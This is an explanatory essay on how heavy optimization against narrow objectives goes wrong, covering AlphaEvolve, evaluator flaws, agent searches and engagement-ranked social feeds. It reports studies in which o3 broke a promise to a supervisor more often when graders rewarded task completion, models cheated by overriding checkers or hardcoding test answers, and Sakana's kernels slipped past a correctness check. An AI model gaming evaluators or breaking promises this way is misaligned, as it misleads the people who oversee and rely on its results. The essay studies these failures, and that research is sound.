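In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined what kind of mistakes models make when they reason for longer. They had models attempt each question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias (being wrong in the same way each time) and variance (being wrong in different ways). Longer attempts at the same question were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget or combining several attempts made errors more consistent.

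Overoptimization should produce the opposite pattern, because a search that exploits a flaw in its score keeps finding the same flaw. So when longer reasoning makes a model less reliable, the usual cause may be that the extra effort doesn't add optimization power. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, tested mostly on questions with known answers, where a clever exploit earns no reward.

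### Later stages of training

Reinforcement learning applies more optimization the longer it runs, and it may change what a model aims for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the four stages of o3's training mentioned earlier. Normally, a model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves like one that aims to satisfy its users, so the researchers had to make the two aims conflict.

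They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy used the style minus how often the second did. If o3 favored the style regardless of the documents, both copies would use it equally often and the gap would be zero.

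Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew from the early stages to the late ones, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the later versions hadn't merely become more responsive to whatever they read. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a clear increase on two of the four main tests and mixed results on the other two.

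The researchers then used documents about honesty. In this test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular editing tool, but it couldn't finish its programming job without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
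| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what the grader rewarded. It wasn't simply less honest, since it kept its promise more often than the early version when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

This comparison is less clean than changing N, because more training also makes a model more skilled. The paper considers other explanations, including that later versions absorb the documents better, and finds that none accounts for the change. But it covers a single training run, and the similar study of Olmo 3 found no increase. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) offers some support from another developer's models. It compared two related DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, on identical tasks and found much more reward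 hacking in R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning.

### Does the harm stay within the task?

The best-of-N sampling experiments show that risk can change while task breadth stays constant, since only the number of candidates varied. They don't show harm spreading beyond the task. Gao and colleagues' overoptimized models gave worse answers to the same prompts, and the robot arm broke safety rules within its own workspace.

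Training can spread cheating from one task to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a programming task where they could cheat by overriding the program that checked their work. On a different set of programming problems, roughly 5% to 40% of the trained models' apparently successful solutions looked like exploits. The highest rate was 41%, up from 4% before training. On these problems, the models cheated in a different way, by writing the expected answers to the visible tests directly into the code. They therefore seem to have learned a general tendency to cheat, though they were still cheating only on programming tests.

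The o3 result is more worrying, because a model that keeps its promises only when a grader rewards it for doing so could be unreliable in almost any job. But the worst outcome of the broken promises in the experiment was a forbidden edit in a test environment.

How far the harm can spread also depends on what actions the system can take. The robot arm would still be choosing between arm movements if it had 75 million candidates instead of 75, but an agent with internet access could find ways to raise its score that have little to do with its job.

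## What happens when a general search method is given a narrow objective?

A general search method with a narrow objective usually produces a narrow result, such as a faster program or a proof, but people can give the same method a different objective. Automated search methods have become far more general since 2016. They have gone from arranging the layers of one kind of neural network to rewriting almost any program that a computer can score, though the scores are still narrow.

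### From network layouts to whole programs

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes an early system that automated a single part of an AI researcher's job, choosing the layout of a neural network. The system trained one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. It then built each of those networks, trained it on 45,000 small photographs and measured its accuracy on 5,000 more. That accuracy determined the controller's reward, so the controller learned to produce layouts that scored well. After the system had tried 12,800 networks, the best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for the best comparable human design.

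The score was very narrow. The range of possible layouts was enormous, though Zoph and Le had restricted it by hand. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of filters (small pattern detectors) from four options each, and it could connect the layer to any earlier one. These choices allowed about 5 × 10⁵⁸ networks with 15 layers, all of the same familiar type and trained in the usual way. The search occupied 800 graphics chips for three to four weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). Researchers soon found methods that needed less computation.

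*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of these restrictions. It searched through whole learning programs built from 65 basic mathematical operations, and deliberately left out anything specific to machine learning. The score was still accuracy on simple image-classification tasks. In such a large space, a program that could learn even a trivial task might be as rare as one in 10¹², so finding it would take about 40 bits of optimization. At 10,000 programs a second, the search's fastest rate, one processor core would need about three years to find one at random.

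AutoML-Zero used evolution to search for machine learning programs. It repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. Starting from empty programs, it rediscovered small neural networks and backpropagation, the standard way of training them.

AutoML-Zero made its changes at random. FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in 2023, had a language model write them, so the search could draw on what the model had learned about programming. DeepMind followed it with AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch could evolve only a single function of 10 to 20 lines and gained nothing from a larger language model, while AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines and works better with better models.

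| System | What was narrow | What was broad | Search effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | Accuracy on one set of images | Layouts for one type of network | 12,800 networks |
| AutoML-Zero | Accuracy on simple image-sorting tasks | Any program made from 65 operations | Up to 10,000 programs a second per core |
| FunSearch | One number from an evaluator | Short functions, written by a small language model | Millions of samples |
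| AlphaEvolve | One or more numbers from an evaluator | Long programs, written by leading language models | Thousands of samples |

Search effort is a poor measure of optimization power here too. AlphaEvolve gets better results from thousands of samples than FunSearch got from millions, partly because its language models use broad knowledge to write better candidates, which avoids much of the trial and error.

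### How AlphaEvolve works

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts it may change. The user also writes an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps, with many candidates in progress at once:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
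2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model responds with edits, each giving a piece of code to find and another to put in its place. The 2025 version used a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the new program. It can start with easy tests, so that bad programs fail before they use much computation.
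5. The new program and its scores go into the database, where good programs are more likely to become parents.

AlphaEvolve lets separate populations evolve side by side and preserves programs of different kinds, because the search could soon get stuck on variations of one idea if the database kept only the top scorers. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, gives program length and complexity as examples of features that can distinguish these kinds.

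Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to test how much each mattered. On two mathematical tasks, results got worse when every prompt started from the original program instead of an evolved one, and when prompts lacked background information. Using only a small language model also worsened results on one of the tasks. So AlphaEvolve's performance on a narrow task depended on both repeated selection and the breadth of the model's knowledge.

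### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, came from Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Programs can treat a large grid as a 4 × 4 arrangement of smaller grids and apply the method at every level, so the reduction compounds. For grids with 4,096 rows and columns, the new method uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

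In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) doubts that this would matter much in practice. He points out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the original grids contain none, so for those grids it would need between 50 and 144 ordinary multiplications, more than Strassen's 49.

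AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In one case it fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

The data-center result is easier to explain. Google's scheduler has to decide which machine should run each new job. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processing capacity, that capacity goes to waste. Suppose a job would take a share c of a machine's free processing capacity and a share m of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found that the scheduler should give the machine the score

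−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefer the machine with the highest score. If the job would take 20% of each resource, the score is −2.4. If it would take 10% of the processing capacity and 50% of the memory, the score is −5.8. The formula therefore favors machines where the job would use up both resources at a similar rate. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, or seven machines in every thousand. Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read it.

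AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small program that runs on AI chips) that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The kernel multiplies large grids of numbers by splitting them into blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the blocks. This made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken only about 5% of training time, so no search for a faster kernel, however strong, could have saved more than that.

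### AlphaEvolve and its successors in 2026

Google now sells AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview in December 2025. Zhong Junbo (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site IT168 that Google opened it to all cloud customers the following July, with prices that depend on the size of the task and the length of the search. A customer can therefore pay for more optimization on the same narrow task.

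AlphaEvolve's range of uses has grown quickly. Google DeepMind's May 2026 progress report, *AlphaEvolve*, describes a 30% reduction in one kind of error in reading DNA and delivery routes 10.4% more efficient. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest AI models, and Google regularly uses the system to design AI chips.

Other developers have built open versions. One, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for mathematical proofs and checks them by computer, solved nine open problems, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes teams of AI agents improving algorithms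 for quantum computers. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reported that the improved algorithms are up to 290 times more efficient. The agents proved them correct in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

### When the evaluator is wrong

A search like this is only as good as its evaluator. In February 2025, the startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster kernels for Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code.

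People outside the company tried the kernels and found otherwise. One user measured a threefold slowdown, and an OpenAI researcher, Lucas Beyer, traced the problem to a subtle error in Sakana's code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Within days, Sakana admitted that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked a reader who had tested the kernels. The company said it had tightened its evaluation code and would revise its results.

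An evolutionary search is especially vulnerable to such flaws. A kernel that skips the work can appear 100 times as fast, while a real improvement might gain 20%, so the search strongly favors the false result. That kernel then becomes a parent, and its descendants inherit the shortcut.

Developers often guard against misleading scores by holding back some test cases. Google tested its new rule for the Gemini kernel on inputs that AlphaEvolve hadn't used during the search. Such tests can reveal a program that works only on the inputs used in the search. But they probably wouldn't have exposed Sakana's problem if the same faulty code had also checked the new cases.

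Google's stronger protection was to keep correctness out of the search's control. AlphaEvolve could change how the Gemini kernel divided up a multiplication but not the multiplication itself. In the data centers, the scheduler had already ruled out machines that couldn't run a job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine. When AlphaEvolve had more freedom to rewrite another kernel, the evaluator compared the new version's outputs with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

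Evaluator flaws remain common. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five collections that developers use to test AI agents. Given only the task description, leading models could exploit the evaluators of 323 tasks (16%). The researchers propose automating the repairs by pitting attempts to exploit an evaluator against attempts to fix it.

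An evaluator without bugs can still reward the wrong thing. DeepMind says it could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead its automatic search to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only when they saw the results.

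### Larger searches in 2026

In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. It proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

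OpenAI's staff directed the search as it went on. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well and others to prove that they don't. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to others.

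OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the price Willison used for a similar estimate. However, OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose costs are unknown. The company started the effort after hearing a rumor that others had solved two of the prize problems, so the agents' success doesn't show that they could have picked out a solvable problem by themselves.

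Anthropic used a smaller search to attack HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found, developed and checked a much better attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and HAWK was not yet in use.

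Several copies of the model worked together in a closed environment where they could run code and read published research. They used general-purpose software similar to Anthropic's ordinary coding tool. The person overseeing them had studied theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

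AlphaEvolve has a simple score to improve at every step, but in these searches the agents had to judge which ideas were promising. The final results were still checkable. A computer can verify a proof in Lean, provided that people have stated the theorem correctly, and anyone can test the attack on HAWK by running it.

Checking isn't always so easy. In the same project, Mythos Preview took about a week to find an improvement to an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack needs far too much data for anyone to run it, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking it before they were satisfied that it was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become a bottleneck as models produce more results of this kind.

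### Is such a system narrow?

Davis calls the range of problems AlphaEvolve can address "remarkably narrow", even by the standards of AI for mathematics, because a computer must be able to score each solution. He also denies that it is an agent and compares it to a desk calculator. AlphaEvolve returns a program, and somebody has to decide whether to use it. If it finds a bad scheduling formula, Google's engineers can test the formula and reject it. AlphaEvolve does not optimize for what happens in the data center afterwards, because nothing there affects its score.

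This describes a single run well. The objective is narrow, the system can affect little besides the candidate programs, and the result is one object that people can inspect. The system has broad knowledge, but so does Drexler's ideal translator, which he considers safe.

The argument against calling AlphaEvolve narrow is that the same system can do many other jobs. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's first announcement of the system, said the method could apply to any problem whose solution can be written as an algorithm and checked automatically. Davis replied that there was "zero evidence" of its usefulness in science outside mathematics. A year later, DeepMind reported results in genetics, quantum physics and the prediction of natural disasters. In these cases AlphaEvolve was mostly improving software that scientists use, so Davis was right that it needs problems a computer can score,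 but there turned out to be a great many such problems.

AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, discovered ways to multiply grids of numbers. According to Davis, DeepMind conceded that it couldn't extend AlphaTensor beyond its original problems, so the system stayed narrow. AlphaEvolve went further on the same task, but it can move to an unrelated one as soon as someone writes a new evaluator. OpenAI's staff could redirect their agents from one famous problem to another with little more than a new prompt, so the agents' task was narrow only because people had chosen a narrow one.

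This matters for safety because a search system's good behavior on one target is little evidence of how it will behave on the next. Someone could use the methods that found a weakness in HAWK to look for one in a cipher that protects real bank accounts. The search might stay within its environment and return only a short program, but an attacker could do enormous damage with that program.

### Is designing a bounded system a bounded task?

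In his 2019 report, Drexler claims that optimizing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. The claim matters to his model because he expects AI services to develop other AI services. If that development required an agent with open-ended goals, the safety of the finished services wouldn't help much.

Results from program search mostly support him. Zoph and Le's controller designed networks to classify images and was rewarded only for their accuracy. AlphaEvolve improved the Gemini kernel in days, work that had taken engineers months. Neither job required a system with the goal of improving AI in general. People chose the target, wrote the evaluator and decided whether to use the result.

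But the reverse isn't true, since a bounded design task can produce a system that isn't bounded. Making a kernel faster is a small job with a clear end, yet this kernel helps train Gemini, a general model. A company could also give a search system a month and a fixed budget to produce the model that scores highest on a broad set of tests. Despite those limits, the resulting model might be able to do almost anything.

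The gains from many bounded tasks can also compound. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has made Gemini cheaper to train, so it helps produce its own future components. Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle of improvement took months. Six-month cycles that each cut training time by 1% would cut it by about 18% over ten years, while one-month cycles that each cut it by 10% would cut it by 72% in a year. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the CUDA Engineer in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), he expected this kind of compounding, in which better AI systems would write better kernels and so make their successors cheaper to train.

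No evaluator in such a sequence measures where the whole sequence is going. The kernel's evaluator measures running time, and the chip designer's measures properties such as area and power. For now, people at Google decide which parts to improve and how fast to proceed. If they gave those decisions to an AI system, its job would be to keep improving AI, a task with no natural end.

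## What do recommender systems show about narrow objectives under heavy optimization?

Recommender systems show that a system with a narrow objective and little general knowledge can still affect hundreds of millions of people. These systems choose which posts, videos or products each person sees. Most social media platforms rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning clicks, likes, replies, viewing time and similar reactions. Experiments give fairly good evidence that this ranking selects some content users say they don't want. The evidence that it changes users' attitudes is mixed, and the claim that it makes people more predictable rests on theory and simulations.

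### How a ranker chooses a post

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, first in March 2023 and again in 2026. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how the 2023 system built a feed:

1. It gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts the user followed and the rest from elsewhere on the platform.
2. A simple model discarded the less promising ones.
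3. A neural network used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post to predict how likely the user was to like the post, reply to it, share it, complain about it and so on.
4. The system multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results.
5. It ranked the posts by this total.

People's reactions to the feed then become training data for later versions of the predictor, which therefore learn mostly from posts that earlier versions selected.

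The 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of replying to a political insult and a 4% chance of liking it. From those two reactions alone, the insult scores 0.425. A friend's holiday photo, with a 1% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like, scores 0.285. The insult ranks higher, although the user is more than seven times as likely to like the photo.

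In January 2026, X replaced the prediction model with a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. The trade site PPC Land reported that the new system had dropped the old hand-designed features. X kept the weighted sum, but in the weights it published in August, a reply counts for 5 instead of 13.5. With those weights, the photo scores 0.20 and the insult 0.17, so the photo now ranks higher.

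The new formula combines about sixty predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, by a blogger who read the code with the help of AI. A like has a weight of 0.5, copying a post's link has a weight of 20, and reporting the post has a weight of −234. The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to reactions that have already happened, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The system then adjusts the total, for example by multiplying the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75.

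Each second that the user will probably spend looking at a post now adds 0.004 points. The Knight First Amendment Institute had praised the 2023 formula for apparently ignoring whether people pause on a post, because people slow down to look at trashy content they would never share. The new weight is small, since an expected pause of 25 seconds adds 0.1 points, as much as a 20% chance of a like.

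### A narrow task with very wide reach

xAI's *Phoenix* (2026), the documentation for the new model, describes finding candidates among millions of items. Choosing the highest-scoring post from a million takes about 20 bits of optimization. The real figure is somewhat lower, because the first, fast stage of the search can miss the best post and because a feed needs more than one. X shows 35 posts at a time, and even the 35th-best of a million is a 15-bit choice. If 100 million people each load one feed, the system makes 3.5 billion such choices.

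Much of this optimization is harmless, because it filters out the majority of posts, which are in languages the user can't read or on subjects they don't care about. If one post in 1,000 is suitable, the first 10 of the 20 bits go to finding the suitable posts, and the other 10 go to choosing which of about a thousand suitable posts comes first. The last 10 bits are the concern, because a post can come first by being useful or by being infuriating.

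The objective is narrow, since it covers one person's reactions to one post, mostly within minutes. The system's knowledge is also narrow, because it has detailed information about who reacts to what but couldn't plan a journey or explain a chemical reaction. Only its reach is wide, whereas AlphaZero was narrow in objective, knowledge and reach. The example of recommenders suggests that a narrow objective and narrow knowledge aren't enough to prevent harm when the reach is this large.

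Recommender systems also fail one of Drexler's conditions for a safe service, that the score should penalize resource use and unintended effects. X's formula deducts points for a predicted mute, block or report. But these deductions cover only harm that the user notices and reacts to in the app, so they omit harm to people who never see the post. The formula also counts the user's time as a gain, although it is a resource whose use should be penalized under Drexler's condition.

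The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing Drexler's report in 2019, worried that AI services would be best at serving goals that are easy to measure. Recommenders fit this worry well because a platform can count clicks within seconds, but it would have to ask people, perhaps months later, whether they are glad they spent the evening scrolling. Drexler also warned about seductive and addictive applications in his report, so he didn't assume that every task-focused service would be good for its users.

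### Do users want what the ranker selects?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test, a February 2023 audit of Twitter that they reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, later published in PNAS Nexus. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the user followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

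The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings usually vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than 68% of those in the chronological feed.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
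| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but its political tweets were angrier than those in the chronological feed, and users wanted them less. Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the score was rising while users' satisfaction, at least with political tweets, was falling.

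Ranking by what people say they want has its own problems. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When they broke ties in favor of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

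Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the ranked feed than posts that agreed with them, because people engage more with content they disagree with. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers let X users choose how much weight to give each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from feeds ranked for engagement.

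Li and Gao looked for the part of X's formula that favors unreliable sources. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of replies, retweets and quotes for tweets linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% for tweets linking to credible ones. The formula adds everything together, so many expected likes and retweets can make up for few expected replies. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system, ran it on simulated users and tried 2,083 sets of weights. About 74% of these gave low-credibility tweets a larger advantage than before. X's August 2026 weights made no significant difference. They barely changed the overall order of posts, although they can reverse the order of a particular insult and a particular photo.

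In the simulation, reducing a post's score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes cut low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by about 8% without lowering expected engagement. Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, but the Stanford researchers see the heavy weight on replies as one way that X rewards outrage. Requiring replies could therefore suppress some false news while promoting more arguments.

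### Does ranking change people's attitudes?

A feed could show people things they don't want without changing what they believe. The largest experiments on whether feeds change beliefs took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes a study of 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users, in which researchers working with Meta switched some people to a chronological feed for three months.

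People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than people who kept the ranked feed. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that the chronological group spent 37% more time there than the average user, while the ranked group spent 73% more. The chronological feed contained less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. The researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

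Other experiments in the same project also did not change attitudes. One removed every reshared post from some people's Facebook feeds, which reduced their exposure to untrustworthy sources and their knowledge of the news. Another, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), cut content from like-minded sources by about a third.

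In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles*, Iyer and Schroeder (2023) argue that people read too much into these null results. Iyer, who spent more than four years at Meta, notes that people's views on important subjects seldom shift when one source of information changes for a few months. The participants' friends, newspapers and politicians were still responding to the usual algorithm. If ranking rewards politicians for being divisive, an experiment that changes individual feeds can't measure that effect, because participants with a chronological feed are still exposed to those politicians.

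A 2023 experiment on X suggests another reason for the null results. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4,965 users were randomly assigned to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of views on policy and current events. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on their views.

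Gauthier and colleagues explain this asymmetry partly by the accounts people follow. The ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after switching it off. So we may learn little about an algorithm's initial effects by turning it off. However, only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which wasn't the default, and people who choose it may respond differently from everyone else. Neither switch changed *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other.

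Two experiments that used a browser extension to rerank feeds did change affective polarization. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. They then moved such posts down in some people's feeds and added more to others' (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*, later published in Science). In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit, including ones that promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties. Both teams measured feelings on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

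| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Ranking off | 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Views 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
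| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 529 | 1 week | 2.5 degrees cooler to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankers | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

These effects are small. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% to gain about two degrees, though they note that American society takes about three years to shift that far. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and users reported slightly fewer positive experiences. Only two of the five rankers significantly reduced polarization when analyzed separately.

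Together with the Twitter audit, the two experiments suggest that engagement ranking raises hostility a little, because it selects more hostile posts and those posts affect people's feelings. But Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm and found no such effect. Piccardi and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile ones got no more than moderate ones, so a ranker might add politics to a feed without adding much hostility.

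### Does ranking make people more predictable?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing people than by learning what they like, because some people's clicks are easier to predict than others'. In his account, optimization favors influence that makes people more predictable. This goes further than saying that feeds influence people, as newspapers also do.

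Suppose a user clicks on 50% of varied posts and 40% of outraged ones, but after seeing 20 outraged posts comes to like them and clicks on 70%. A ranker that maximizes only the chance of the next click will never show this user an outraged post, while one that maximizes clicks over the next 100 posts will show only outraged posts. The first 20 would get an average of 8 clicks and the other 80 would get 56, for a total of 64, compared with 50 for varied posts. The changed user is also more predictable, since a guess that they will click is now right 70% of the time.

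Both rankers have the same task, information and reach. The second ranker's objective covers a longer period, so it is broader in one of the ways Drexler wants to limit. X's published formula looks more like the first ranker's objective, because it adds up predicted reactions to individual posts.

David Krueger and colleagues argued in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that such short-sightedness may not last. In small simulations, they rewarded each learning program only for its immediate results. Some programs nevertheless began to influence their own future inputs once an outer process repeatedly copied the best performers. Social media companies run this kind of outer process when they test versions of a ranking algorithm on different groups of users. Milli and colleagues note that the companies look for versions that keep people coming back. A version that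 happened to make its users more habitual could win the comparison without anyone intending that result. Changes that take years to appear, however, would have little effect on a two-week test.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train recommenders on simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. Recommenders that maximized long-term engagement learned to shift those tastes. The researchers reduced this effect by penalizing recommenders for shifting tastes further than a set of trusted recommenders would have. The penalized recommenders still achieved good engagement.

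These studies show that the incentive exists and that a learning system can find it. But researchers built the simulated users to be changeable, so the results don't measure how changeable real people are. The closest real evidence is that X's ranked feed had a lasting effect on which accounts people followed, which could be a by-product of showing them posts they were likely to react to. Russell's claim also requires evidence that the ranker could predict these people better afterwards, and that this advantage helped the version of the algorithm that changed them survive. The field experiments measured attitudes, engagement and follows, which can't establish either.

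### Business choices or optimization?

One could object that optimization isn't to blame for any of this. A ranker maximizes whatever score a company gives it, and *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* observes that companies usually choose metrics that maximize profit. On this view, the problem is an advertising business that would find a way to hold people's attention even without a powerful ranker.

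Facebook's history partly supports the objection. Iyer and Schroeder recount that after dozens of internal studies, the company stopped optimizing political posts for comments and reshares, and gave both less weight for all other posts. It had found that removing some of these incentives reduced reports of bullying and views of misinformation. Facebook achieved these improvements by changing the objective, without having to optimize less heavily.

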